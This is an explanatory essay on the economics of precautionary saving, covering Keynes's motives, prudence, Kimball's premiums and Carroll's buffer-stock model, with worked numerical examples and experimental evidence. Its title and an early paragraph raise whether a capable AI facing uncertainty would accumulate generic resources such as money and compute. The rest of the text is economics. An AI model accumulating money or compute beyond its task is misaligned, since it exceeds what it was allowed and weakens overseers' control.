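# Precautionary saving, corporate cash, and whether an AI would hoard money and compute

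## Precautionary reserves and the terms used to analyse them

Precautionary saving is saving that people and companies do only because the future is uncertain. They keep money they have no present use for in case their income falls or an unexpected bill arrives.

A clerk earns $40,000 every year. A freelance translator earns the same on average, but has an even chance each year of earning $16,000 or $64,000 and cannot tell in advance which it will be. Companies differ in the same way. A water utility may take in $10 million of cash from its operations every year, while a toy maker with the same average takes in $2 million or $18 million, depending on whether that year's toy sells. If each pair is otherwise alike, but the translator keeps more money in the bank than the clerk and the toy maker keeps more than the utility, the extra money is precautionary.

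The question is whether unpredictability alone leads an agent to accumulate generic resources, meaning resources that are useful for almost anything, and whether it would lead an AI to do so. A capable AI system that cannot foresee events in detail may collect resources that are useful whatever happens, most obviously money and compute (computing power, held as chips or as rights to use them for a time). Economists worked out their answers for households and firms, so applying them to an AI system is an inference that holds only as far as the system resembles the savers in the theory.

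### Three reasons to hold resources

A bank balance doesn't show what its owner is keeping the money for. Suppose the translator owns $30,000. Of this, $10,000 is in equipment she works with every day, and $8,000 will go on a tax bill due in April. She keeps the other $12,000 in case something unexpected comes up, such as a broken boiler, a client who fails to pay, or a better office at a low rent. The equipment has a productive use and the tax money meets a known future need, so only the $12,000 is precautionary. If she were guaranteed $40,000 a year and a life without surprises, she would still want the equipment and still owe the tax, but she could spend the $12,000.

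In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the British economist John Maynard Keynes listed eight motives for saving. Three match the division above: Precaution (a reserve against unforeseen contingencies), Foresight (provision for old age or a child's education) and Enterprise (funds for business or speculative projects). Four others (interest, a rising standard of living, a bequest and miserliness) are easy to distinguish from precaution. The last, Independence, is harder to distinguish because it also leads people to accumulate generic resources. Keynes meant by it the enjoyment of being free and able to act, even with no particular act in mind. A person with this motive would keep saving in a perfectly predictable world, because they enjoy the ability to act for its own sake.

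Keynes gave four motives for business corporations to save. One was again enterprise, here the wish to invest without borrowing or raising new capital. Another, the liquidity motive, was to have resources ready for "emergencies, difficulties and depressions". The third was to show a gradually rising income, and the fourth was to pay off debt and write down assets ahead of time. A toy maker may therefore hold a lot of cash because its managers fear a bad Christmas or because they are planning a second factory.

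Carroll and Kimball (2006), in *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth*, also distinguish a flow from a stock. Precautionary saving is the amount by which people reduce current spending because they know their future income is risky. Precautionary wealth is the total they have accumulated by doing so. If the translator puts away $3,000 a year for four years and then stops, her precautionary saving in the fifth year is zero, but her precautionary wealth is $12,000. A low saving rate is therefore poor evidence that someone has no reserve.

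Measuring the precautionary part is difficult because, as Keynes remarked, money held for several purposes forms a single pool, which the owner need not divide up even in his own mind. Researchers can look for a real version of the clerk and the translator. Carroll and Kimball describe one that Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln found in Germany. Before the Berlin Wall fell, East German civil servants faced about the same income uncertainty as other East Germans. After reunification, the civil servants got essentially the same safe jobs in the new government, while most other people's incomes became far less certain. Saving rates rose sharply among the others but not among the civil servants.

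This case is useful because few East Germans had chosen their occupation based on its risk. In West Germany, people who disliked risk could choose the civil service, and saving rates hardly differed between civil servants and other workers. Comparing safe and risky occupations can therefore hide a real precautionary motive. The East German comparison cancels out any effect reunification had equally on both groups, but if workers outside the civil service also came to expect lower incomes on average, some of their extra saving was a response to that expectation rather than to risk.

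### The precautionary motive for holding money

A saver decides how much to keep back from spending and in what form to keep it. Keynes thought that earlier theories of interest had neglected the second decision, and he set out the precautionary motive in its classic form while explaining why anyone would hold savings as money. He distinguished it from the transactions motive (holding cash to cover the gap between being paid and paying others) and the speculative motive (holding cash because one expects to know better than the market what comes next).

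Keynes included both "contingencies requiring sudden expenditure" and "unforeseen opportunities of advantageous purchases" in the precautionary motive, so it covers the translator's cheap office as well as her broken boiler. He also included holding an asset of fixed money value to meet a later debt of fixed money value. That is closer to the April tax bill, so his category is somewhat wider than the modern one.

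Keynes also named two things that weaken the motive. The first is cheap, reliable borrowing, because nobody needs to hold idle cash if an overdraft will supply it when needed. The second is the cost of holding cash when the owner must pass up a profitable asset to do so, though Keynes suspected this was a minor influence unless the cost changed a great deal. The borrowing condition has proved more fruitful, because lenders are often least willing to lend when the borrower's need is greatest.

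A year later, Keynes (1937) gave a broader account in *The General Theory of Employment*. He asked why anyone would hold money, which yields nothing, when almost every other store of wealth yields something. His answer was that the desire to hold money is "a barometer of the degree of our distrust of our own calculations". He used "uncertainty" for matters on which he saw no scientific basis for any probability, such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time, or the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete. He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, because its odds can be calculated.

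Keynes also pointed out that people cannot all hoard more money at once, because its supply is limited. When a crisis makes everyone want to, the total hoard barely changes, but the rate of interest, the reward people demand for parting with cash, rises. A stronger wish for reserves can therefore raise their price without making them larger.

The formal theory, which Carroll and Kimball trace to a two-period model that Leland published in 1968, mostly leaves incalculable uncertainty aside. In the standard analysis that followed, the saver has definite beliefs about how likely each future income is. This assumption makes exact results possible, but they apply more directly to calculable risks like roulette than to the uncertainty that worried Keynes.

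### Liquidity and carrying cost

A liquid reserve is a holding that its owner can spend on almost anything, quickly and at little loss. Keynes contrasted immediate command over goods in general with deferred command over specific goods. The translator's $12,000 in a current account gives her immediate command. The same sum in a part-share of a holiday flat is closer to deferred command, since she would have to find a buyer before she could mend the boiler. Liquidity comes in degrees, and Keynes thought the line between money and debt could be drawn wherever suited the problem at hand, so money might be whatever the owner can recover within three months, three days or three hours.

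Liquidity usually has a carrying cost, which is what the owner of a reserve loses by holding it instead of investing or spending it. If the toy maker keeps $5 million in an account that pays 1 per cent when a new production line would return 6 per cent, the reserve costs it $250,000 a year. Managers who know this and keep the money anyway must think that having it at hand is worth at least that much.

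Keynes used "carrying cost" in a narrower sense, for storage and for wastage through the passage of time, and counted an asset's yield separately. The total return on holding an asset, measured in units of that asset, was then

q − c + l,

where q is the yield, c the carrying cost in his sense, and l the liquidity premium, meaning what people would pay for the convenience or security of having the asset at their disposal. A house has a large q. A heap of wheat has mostly c, because it rots and takes up room. Money has almost no q and almost no c, so its return is nearly all l.

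The formula also bears on how large a reserve can sensibly grow. A modest stock of wheat is convenient for a miller, but Keynes pointed out that beyond some level the costs of storage and waste exceed any advantage. Money has no such built-in limit, so the main check on hoarding it is the return the owner gives up.

### Expected value, utility and risk

The average used so far is called the expected value, which is the sum of a gamble's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For the translator, that is ½ × $16,000 + ½ × $64,000 = $40,000. Volatility is how widely the results vary around the expected value, and its usual measure is the standard deviation. Both of the translator's possible incomes are $24,000 from the average, so her standard deviation is $24,000, while the clerk's is zero.

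To describe which income an agent prefers, economists use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers options with the higher expected number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would be worth 4.4 and taking it only 4. The umbrella is a small reserve that is a nuisance to carry, and whether to take it depends on how bad a soaking is compared with that nuisance, which a ranking of outcomes from best to worst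 does not show.

Suppose that the translator's utility from money is the square root of her income in thousands of dollars, so that her two incomes have utilities of 4 and 8. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of money, which is the slope of this function. It falls as income rises, so an additional $1,000 adds about 0.12 to her utility in the bad year and about 0.06 in the good one. Her expected utility is 6, the same as the utility of a certain $36,000. She would therefore exchange her erratic income, which averages $40,000, for any steady salary above $36,000.

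Preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average is called risk aversion. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average, has constant marginal utility, and would not give up a dollar for the steadier income. An investor who owns small stakes in hundreds of companies might be nearly risk-neutral about the toy maker, and would see no difference between its cash flow and the utility company's unless running short of cash in a bad year lowered the average.

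Whether a gamble is worth taking also depends on wealth. Bernoulli's 1738 example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. A rich man does well to buy it for 9,000, but a pauper does not, because that sum matters far more to him.

Some people doubt that risk aversion and falling marginal utility are the same thing. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, illustrates the doubt with two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys each of several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large possible gain. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, and expected utility theory has to describe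 them with the same utility curve although their reasons differ.

The dispute has consequences for saving. In *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, Ventura and Horioka (2025) cite Yaari's proof that under one of the rival theories, any risk-averse consumer saves against risk. Under expected utility, risk aversion alone is normally not enough. It implies that the translator would pay to remove the uncertainty in her income, but saving doesn't remove it. Saving moves money from this year to the next and leaves next year's two possible incomes as far apart as before.

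Ventura and Horioka illustrate the gap with an example. A consumer has 20 units of income now and 20 next period, and her marginal utility falls linearly with consumption. She learns that she has a 50% chance of losing all of next period's income, and responds by saving 5. The news has cut her expected income next period from 20 to 10, and she would also save 5 if she knew for certain that she would receive 10, since that would give her 15 in each period. Ventura and Horioka therefore treat this as a weaker form of precautionary saving, caused by a fall in expected income. They add that many real risks, such as unemployment and illness, are one-sided in the same way.

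If next period's income is instead either 0 or 40 with equal chances, which restores the average, the same consumer saves nothing, even though she is risk-averse and her future income is very uncertain. Such a spread would normally make her save only if her marginal utility rose more and more steeply as money ran short, a property economists call prudence. The translator's square-root utility function has this property.

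## A saver with uncertain income

Suppose a saver has an income of $100 this year and will have either $50 or $150 next year, with equal chances. Savings earn no interest, she cares as much about next year as about this one, and she needs nothing afterwards. If she were certain to receive next year's average income of $100, she would spend $100 each year and save nothing, so anything she saves because of the uncertainty is precautionary.

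Leland's *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968) and Sandmo's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (1970) used two-period models like this one to work out when uncertain income raises saving. Kimball's *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1989) then showed how to measure how strong the precautionary motive is.

### Comparing a dollar now with a dollar later

If the saver has chosen well, she cannot gain by moving one more dollar from one year to the other. Let s be the amount she saves, y next year's income and u′ her marginal utility. Her best choice satisfies

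u′(100 − s) = E[u′(y + s)],

where E stands for the expected value. The left side is the utility she loses by giving up a dollar this year, and the right side is the utility she expects to gain from having it next year. If the right side is larger, she should save more. Doing so raises the left side, because she has less to spend this year, and lowers the right side, because she has more next year. She stops when the two are equal.

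Uncertainty changes only the right side. An extra dollar is worth more to her if she gets $50 than if she gets a guaranteed $100, and less if she gets $150. She saves more under uncertainty if the rise in the dollar's value at $50 is larger than the fall at $150. This happens when her marginal utility is convex, which economists call prudence. If marginal utility falls in a straight line, the two changes cancel, which is why Ventura and Horioka's consumer saved nothing when her income would be 0 or 40. If marginal utility is concave, uncertainty makes her save less.

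Take logarithmic utility, for which marginal utility is 1 divided by spending. If the saver saves nothing, an extra dollar is worth 0.0100 this year. Next year it will be worth 0.0200 or 0.0067, which averages 0.0133, so she should save. The best amount solves

1/(100 − s) = ½ × 1/(50 + s) + ½ × 1/(150 + s).

This simplifies to s² + 100s − 1,250 = 0, so s is about 11.24. She spends $88.76 this year and either $61.24 or $161.24 next year.

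If her utility is instead quadratic, for example c − c²/400, where c is spending of up to $200, her marginal utility is a straight line, 1 − c/200. An extra dollar is worth 0.5 this year and either 0.75 or 0.25 next year. Next year's values also average 0.5, so she saves nothing. She still dislikes the gamble almost as much as the logarithmic saver does, as the certain incomes in the table show.

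| Utility | Value of a dollar this year, with no saving | Expected value of a dollar next year, with no saving | Certain income she would accept instead of $50 or $150 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.0100 | 0.0133 | $86.60 | $11.24 |
| Quadratic | 0.5 | 0.5 | $88.20 | $0 |
| Linear (risk-neutral) | 1 | 1 | $100 | No reason to save |

For a risk-neutral saver, every dollar is worth the same in both years and in both outcomes, so she doesn't mind how much she saves, and uncertainty gives her no reason to save. If savings paid interest, she would save as much as she could, and if she cared slightly less about next year, she would spend everything now. In either case, she would do the same if her income were certain.

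To isolate the effect of risk, Sandmo moved the possible incomes apart while keeping their average fixed. He started with an income of 10 or 20, multiplied both by 1.2 to get 12 or 24, and then subtracted 3 to get 9 or 21. The average is still 15, but the variance (the average squared distance from 15) has risen from 25 to 36. He proved that this kind of change raises saving if people become less averse to a given gamble as their future consumption rises and their present consumption falls.

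Sandmo's condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Convex marginal utility is enough when total utility is the sum of each year's utility, as it is here. Most economists do accept that people mind a given gamble less as they get richer, because rich people put more money into risky investments. Quadratic utility implies the opposite, so it is a useful counterexample but describes most savers poorly.

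### How strong the motive is

Kimball noticed that the mathematics of precautionary saving is the mathematics of risk aversion moved up by one derivative. The standard measure of absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′, which compares the curvature of utility with its slope. If marginal utility takes the place of utility, the result is

absolute prudence = −u‴/u″.

Kimball chose the word "prudence" for the tendency to prepare for uncertainty, as distinct from the wish to avoid it. The quadratic saver would avoid the gamble if she could, but she doesn't save more to prepare for it when she can't.

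Absolute prudence also gives an estimate of how much a risk matters. Kimball defined a precautionary premium as the certain cut in future income that would have the same effect on saving as the risk. For a small risk,

precautionary premium ≈ ½ × absolute prudence × variance.

With logarithmic utility, u″ is −1/c² and u‴ is 2/c³, so absolute prudence is 2/c, which is 0.02 when spending is $100. Each of next year's possible incomes is $50 from the average, so the variance is 2,500 and the premium is ½ × 0.02 × 2,500 = $25.

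The saver doesn't put aside the whole $25. If she knew that next year's income would be $75, she would share the loss between the two years by spending $87.50 in each, which means saving $12.50. This is a little more than the correct answer of $11.24, because her saving raises her average spending next year to $111.24. At that level her prudence is about 0.018 and the premium is $22.47, and half of that is $11.24. (The formula happens to be exact for logarithmic utility and an even gamble between two amounts. In most cases it is an approximation.)

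An extra $20.71 in both of next year's outcomes would bring her spending this year back to $100. Kimball called this amount the compensating premium, and for small risks it is close to the other premium.

Prudence is greater than risk aversion for anyone whose absolute risk aversion falls with wealth. Suppose an insurer offers to replace the logarithmic saver's uncertain income next year with a certain $100, for a fee payable then. The most she would pay is about $12.17. At that fee she would be no better off than without insurance, but she would save less, spending $93.92 this year instead of $88.76.

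The precautionary premium for two risks together can also exceed the sum of their separate premiums. For the logarithmic saver at average spending of $100, one gamble of plus or minus $25 has a premium of $6.25. Two independent gambles of this size have a premium of $14.29, rather than $12.50, because she might lose both, and an extra dollar is worth most to her then. Kimball showed that the same is true of a broad class of commonly used utility functions.

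### How prudence changes with wealth

Many economists assume constant relative risk aversion, under which a person's attitude to a gamble depends on its size as a share of their wealth. Marginal utility is then c to the power −γ, where c is spending and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Absolute prudence is (γ + 1)/c, and multiplying it by spending gives relative prudence, γ + 1. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1, so its relative prudence is 2. If γ is 2, relative prudence is 3, and the saver whose future income will be either $50 or $150 saves about $14.80.

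Under this assumption, how much a risk matters depends on its size relative to the saver's resources, so a given risk matters less to a richer person. Suppose that a logarithmic saver has $1,000 this year and will have either $950 or $1,050 next year. The risk is still $50 in each direction, but she saves only about $1.25. If her risk were also ten times as large, so that she faced either $500 or $1,500, she would save about $112.

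A windfall has a similar effect. Without uncertainty, the saver would spend half of any extra dollar this year. In the example with $50 or $150, she spends about 55 cents, because being richer reduces her need for a reserve. Kimball proved that income risk increases the share spent this year whenever absolute prudence falls with wealth.

Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) is different. Its marginal utility is proportional to e to the power −αc, where α is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. Each further derivative multiplies the function by −α, so absolute prudence is also α, at every level of wealth. If next year's income follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², the expected marginal utility of next year's spending is the same as if she were certain to spend ½ασ² less than the average. With an average income of $100 in both years, the saver's condition becomes

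100 − s = 100 + s − ½ασ²,

which gives

s = ¼ασ².

The premium is half the coefficient times the variance, and the saver again saves half the premium. If α is 0.02 and the variance is 2,500, she saves $12.50. She would save the same amount if she had a million dollars in each year and faced the same risk. If her income were equally likely to be $50 or $150 instead of normally distributed, she would save $10.84, because incomes far below $50 would be impossible.

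These simple formulas make CARA popular with theorists, and researchers have since tried it as a training target for language models. Its weakness as a description of people is that it implies a millionaire would pay as much as a poor person to avoid risking $50 on a coin toss.

### Risky returns and risky prices

In all these examples the saver's income is uncertain but her savings are safe. Sandmo began his article with two older remarks that seem to conflict. The economist Kenneth Boulding expected a man with a safe job to save less than one with an uncertain job. Decades earlier, Alfred Marshall argued that people in early times saved little because of insecurity, since someone stronger might take the small store of wealth a peasant had built up. Sandmo pointed out that Boulding meant risk to income and Marshall meant risk to the savings themselves.

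Risk to savings makes saving less attractive, because the more a saver puts away, the more she stands to lose. But it also gives her a reason to save more, since she needs a larger sum to protect herself against a very poor year. Sandmo confirmed Levhari and Srinivasan's result that, under constant relative risk aversion, which effect is stronger depends on whether γ is above or below 1.

Suppose the saver has $100 this year and no income next year, and her savings will either shrink or grow by half. If her savings were safe, she would save $50. With the risk, she saves about $53.60 if γ is 2, exactly $50 if γ is 1 and about $48.30 if γ is ½. Her marginal utility is convex in all three cases, so prudence alone doesn't determine whether this risk makes her save more. When γ is 1, a dollar of spending is worth twice as much to her in the bad outcome as it would be with safe savings, but each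 dollar she saved has become 50 cents, so the two effects cancel.

Sandmo warned that self-employed people's higher saving is weak evidence of a precautionary motive, even though their incomes are less certain than employees'. A farmer's future income, for example, depends partly on how much he puts into the farm. Comparing him with a clerk is therefore closer to a test of how people respond to risky returns, for which the theory makes no definite prediction.

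Uncertain prices are another exception. In *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?*, Janiak and Rojas King (2024) study a consumer with logarithmic utility and a known money wage who cannot predict the price of goods. Her real wage is as uncertain as if her money wage varied, yet she saves no more than she would if prices were predictable. Each period she spends a fixed share of her total wealth, measured in money, and buys more or fewer goods depending on the price.

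A two-year version shows why. Next year the saver can buy an amount equal to her money divided by the price, and the logarithm of this amount is the logarithm of the money minus the logarithm of the price. Her saving changes only the money, so the price term does not affect her decision. The argument depends on the logarithm and on her being able to borrow. When Janiak and Rojas King simulated consumers who could not borrow, raising the standard deviation of the real wage from 0.17 to 0.25 roughly doubled average savings, whether the uncertainty came from prices or from wages. Wage uncertainty had a slightly larger effect.

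### Attitudes to risk and attitudes to time

So far, one utility function has described both how much the saver dislikes gambles and how much she dislikes uneven spending from year to year. The two could easily differ. Someone might hate gambles but not mind living cheaply this year to live well the next.

Kimball and Weil (2003), in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*, separate a saver's attitude to risk from her attitude to time. Their saver first uses one function, for her attitude to risk, to find the certain amount she considers as good as next year's uncertain spending. She then uses a different function, for her attitude to time, to compare that amount with this year's spending. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures how willing she is to let her spending differ between years in return for a gain. It does not measure impatience,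 which means caring less about next year because it is later.

In this model, the strength of the precautionary motive for small risks is

a × (1 + e × t),

where a is absolute risk aversion, e is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and t is the percentage by which the saver's tolerance for risk (1/a) rises when her wealth rises by 1 per cent. Under constant relative risk aversion t is 1, so relative prudence becomes γ(1 + e). The standard theory forces e to equal 1/γ, which brings back the earlier result of γ + 1. Under CARA t is zero, so the precautionary motive is exactly as strong as risk aversion, whatever the saver's attitude to time.

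The difference can be large. If the saver with $50 or $150 has a logarithmic attitude to risk, she saves about $15.50 when e is 2 and $11.24, as before, when e is 1. Her saving falls towards $6.25 as e approaches zero. A saver with a quadratic attitude to risk, who saves nothing in the standard theory, also saves $6.25 when e is close to zero. She values the gamble at less than its average, so next year looks poorer to her than this one, and she saves to even out the two years.

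If a is zero, the saver is risk-neutral and the whole expression is zero, so she has no precautionary motive even if she insists on perfectly even spending. She plans as if the gamble were a certain $100.

Attitudes to time matter even more when returns are risky. In *Capital Risk*, Selden and Wei (2018) compare a saver who can hold only a safe asset with one who can also buy a risky asset that pays more on average. With constant relative risk aversion and a constant elasticity of substitution, the saver with access to the risky asset saves more in total only if that elasticity is greater than 1. In one of their examples, she puts more into the safe asset only if the elasticity is about 5, which they consider unrealistic. Neither result depends much on prudence. They also object to calling the additional saving "precautionary", because the saver chooses to take the risk.

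### Whether people are prudent

We can't tell from the theory whether real people have convex marginal utility. Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011) tested this in *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions* by asking 3,566 people to choose between lotteries, a method that doesn't assume a particular utility function. Of these people, 3,457 belonged to a panel representative of the Dutch population and 109 were university students.

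In one task, the participant would receive either €90 or €60 with equal probability. She also had to accept a fair gamble that would add or subtract €20, but could choose whether to attach it to the €90 or the €60. A prudent person attaches it to the €90, where she can better afford to lose. Under expected utility, this preference is equivalent to having convex marginal utility. Someone with quadratic utility wouldn't care, because the gamble would lower her expected utility by the same amount either way.

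Each participant made five choices of this kind. On average they chose the prudent option 3.45 times (69 per cent), compared with 2.5 expected from random choice. The students chose it 4.45 times (89 per cent). In some groups one person in ten received a real payment, worth about €70 on average, and in others the money was imaginary. Choices did not differ significantly between real and imaginary money, or when the imaginary amounts were multiplied by 150 to bring them close to a typical annual income.

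On a further question, about 61 per cent of participants answered as if their relative prudence was greater than 2, the value for logarithmic utility. Noussair and colleagues also fitted standard utility functions to all the choices and estimated a representative person's relative prudence at between 1.68 and 2.24. The logarithmic saver who puts aside $11.24 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the average participant, although individuals varied widely.

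People who made more prudent choices in the experiment tended to be wealthier. They were also more likely to have a savings account and less likely to have credit card debt, while risk aversion had no such relationship. These are correlations, and more educated participants were also more prudent, but the results fit the theory's claim that saving depends on prudence rather than risk aversion.

Risk aversion and prudence tend to go together. Participants who always chose the safe option in a separate test of risk aversion made 3.87 prudent choices on average, compared with 2.27 among those who never did. This supports the earlier explanation of why West German civil servants saved about as much as other workers.

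Choosing between lotteries is different from saving, so Bostian and Heinzel (2011), in *Prudential Saving*, gave students an income and let them save part of it for a second payment, which came at least a few days later and depended on an uncertain income or interest rate. Average relative risk aversion (γ) was 2.06 and average relative prudence was 3.90, higher than the 3.06 given by the standard formula, γ + 1. The experiment was small and its design assumed that people are prudent, so it can suggest how strong prudence is but not whether people have it.

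Estimates of prudence from household data vary widely. In *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, Heinzel and Peter (2022) list estimates of relative prudence from 0.312, the highest figure in a well-known American study by Dynan, to 8.65, which came from hypothetical survey choices. They suggest that estimates differ partly because people can prepare for risk in other ways, such as buying insurance or preventing losses. Someone who does this will save less than her prudence alone would imply, so a researcher who looks only at savings may conclude that she isn't prudent.

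A person's prudence may vary with circumstances. Lau and Yoo (2022) found that the strength of the same person's prudence varied across the incomes in their experiment, which a simple count of prudent choices can hide. Prudence also seems to depend on how people learn about a risk. In *Experiencing risk* (2021), prudence was widespread when participants read the odds, but there was no evidence of it when they had to learn the odds by sampling outcomes. Real savers learn how unstable their income is mostly by living through good and bad years, so experiments that tell people the odds may overstate how prudently people save.

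## Households that cannot borrow freely

So far the saver has planned for only two years, has not wanted to spend next year's income early, and has had no trouble borrowing. Most households plan for decades, many would like to spend some of their future income now, and lenders often refuse them when they most need money. The economist Angus Deaton published a model of such households in 1991 and called their behaviour buffer-stock saving. *The Buffer-Stock Theory of Saving* (Carroll, 1992) added the risk of a year with almost no income. A buffer-stock household keeps a modest reserve, runs it down in bad years and rebuilds it afterwards. Its target reserve is the level to which the reserve returns, measured relative to the household's income.

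### Two households and one target

The households in Carroll's model are impatient and prudent. They are impatient in that they would borrow to spend more now if their future income were certain, either because they care less about the future or because they expect to earn more later. Prudence gives them a reason to hold money instead. This reason gets stronger as their savings shrink, so impatience and prudence balance at some level of savings.

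A simplified version shows how. Two households have logarithmic utility and earn $50,000 in a normal year, but each has a 5 per cent chance of earning nothing next year. Savings pay no interest. Each household gives next year's utility 80 per cent of the weight it gives this year's, and plans only one year ahead. If m is the money it has this year (income plus savings) and s is what it keeps for next year, both in thousands of dollars, its best choice satisfies

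1/(m − s) = 0.8 × [0.05/s + 0.95/(s + 50)].

One household starts with no savings and the other with $40,000. If next year's income were certain to be its average, $47,500, the poorer household would borrow $4,170. Because of the risk, it saves $4,830 instead, a difference of $9,000. The richer household would keep $13,610 of its savings if its income were certain. With the risk, it keeps $17,000 and spends $73,000, far more than it earns. The risk raises its savings by only $3,390 because a household with that much money can already survive a bad year.

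If both households then go on receiving their normal income, their savings converge.

| Savings at the end of | Household that started with nothing | Household that started with $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $4,830 | $17,000 |
| Year 2 | $5,870 | $9,080 |
| Year 3 | $6,110 | $6,890 |
| Year 4 | $6,160 | $6,350 |

Both are approaching $6,180, or about 12 per cent of a normal year's income. A household with exactly this much saved spends its income and leaves its savings alone. If it then has a year without income, it lives on $5,920, keeps $260 in case the next year is as bad, and starts rebuilding its savings when its income returns.

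### How large the target is

Carroll studied the income risks households face using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American households since 1968. He looked at the incomes of 1,238 households from 1976 to 1985, counting benefits and every family member's earnings but not returns on savings. In 81 of the 12,380 yearly observations (0.65 per cent), a household's income fell below a tenth of its own average. Most of these falls were real. Among people who were not self-employed, they usually came in the same year as unemployment, injury or illness, or just after it, and income mostly recovered within a year. Carroll set the yearly chance of zero income in his model at 0.5 per cent.

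Carroll divided the remaining changes in income into temporary shocks, such as a lost bonus, and permanent ones, such as a move to a worse-paid trade. Each kind had a standard deviation of about 15 per cent a year. If these figures were accurate, about a third of households would see their permanent income rise or fall by more than 15 per cent in any year. Because people misreport their incomes, he used 10 per cent for both.

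He also assumed that savings earn no interest, income grows by 2 per cent a year, households discount the future by 10 per cent a year, and relative risk aversion (γ) is 3. The target is then 44 per cent of a year's labour income, or a little over five months' pay. The table gives the target when only one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Lower value | Target | Higher value | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
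| Yearly chance of zero income | 0.1% | 26% | 1% | 56% |
| Standard deviation of temporary shocks | 0% | 42% | 15% | 46% |
| Standard deviation of permanent shocks | 0% | 39% | 15% | 57% |
| Interest rate | 0% | 44% | 4% | 53% |
| Growth of income | 0% | 60% | 4% | 37% |
| Discount rate | 5% | 54% | 15% | 38% |
| Relative risk aversion (γ) | 1 | 6% | 5 | 88% |

Rare disasters affect the target much more than ordinary ups and downs in income. Removing temporary shocks lowers the target by only two points, while reducing the chance of zero income from one year in 200 to one in 1,000 lowers it by 18. The interest rate, which determines part of the cost of holding a reserve, has a modest effect, as Keynes suspected.

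The target depends most on risk aversion, the assumption with the least support from data. Carroll set it at 3 after some experimentation, because values of 5 or more, which many empirical studies had suggested, made households save an unreasonable amount. He pointed out that a 1989 financial planning guide recommended liquid assets worth four to six months' pay, but this agreement is weak support for the model because he had rejected values that gave implausible results. The average participant in Noussair and colleagues' lottery experiment resembled a logarithmic saver (γ = 1), who would aim for only three weeks' pay in Carroll's model.

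The target is a ratio of reserves to income, so a permanent pay rise increases the reserve a household wants to hold. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and holds its target reserve of $22,000. If its income rises permanently to $60,000, its target rises to $26,400, leaving it $4,400 short. Carroll (2001), in *Precautionary Saving and the Marginal Propensity to Consume out of Permanent Income*, shows that for this reason buffer-stock savers do not immediately spend all of a permanent increase in income.

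A rise in risk has a large but mostly temporary effect on saving. If the yearly chance of zero income doubles from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the target reserve rises from 44 to 56 per cent of income. The household cuts its spending sharply in the first year, then gradually raises it as the reserve grows. Once it reaches the new target, it saves only enough for the reserve to keep up with its income. That takes about 1.1 per cent of its pay, compared with 0.9 per cent before the risk rose. In American national data, Carroll also found that people saved more when fears of unemployment were high or rising, even after he allowed for expected income growth. But they cut their spending more slowly than the model predicts.

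### Borrowing limits

Carroll's households never owe more than their assets are worth, even though no lender limits their borrowing. His utility function makes a year with no spending infinitely bad. A household might earn nothing in its last year, so it always saves at least a little the year before. It might also earn nothing in that earlier year, so it cannot risk entering it with nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year of its life.

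Even a tiny risk of earning nothing can lead a household to save instead of borrow. In the simplified example, a household with no savings and a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning nothing next year saves $190. With a 1 in 10,000 chance it saves $20, and with no chance it borrows $5,560. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) proves more generally that as the chance of zero income approaches zero, the household behaves more and more like one that faces no such risk but is forbidden to borrow.

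This result depends on the assumption that income could fall to zero, but many people can count on benefits or relatives for a minimum income. A household certain to receive at least $5,000 every year, and able to borrow indefinitely at 5 per cent, could always pay the interest on a debt of $100,000, so fear of zero income would not stop it from borrowing. Limits set by lenders then become important. Deaton assumed such a limit, and many households in his model held no savings much of the time. Carroll thought this was because their incomes were too safe, since the model included nothing like unemployment.

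A borrowing limit can also cause precautionary saving in someone who isn't prudent. The quadratic saver, whose marginal utility is 1 − c/200 when she spends c dollars, saved nothing when her income next year would be either $50 or $150. Now she lives for three years and earns $100 this year, $50 or $150 next year, and $100 in the third. If she can borrow, she still saves nothing this year. In a bad second year she would borrow $25 and spend $75, and in a good one she would save $25 and spend $125. An extra dollar in the second year would therefore add either 0.625 or 0.375 to her utility, an average of 0.5, which is the same as an extra dollar would add this year.

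Suppose instead that she cannot borrow. If she saves nothing this year and then earns $50, she can spend only $50, and an extra dollar is worth 0.75. In the good outcome it is still worth 0.375. The average is now 0.5625, so she should save, and the best amount to save is $7.14. If she were certain of $100 next year, she would save nothing, so the whole $7.14 is precautionary saving.

*Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving* (Carroll and Kimball, 2001) gives the general explanation. When the saver has less than $100 in the second year, she spends every extra dollar at once. When she has more, she divides each extra dollar between two years, so as her money grows, the value of an extra dollar falls only half as fast as it does below $100. This change in slope makes that value a convex function of her money, as prudence does.

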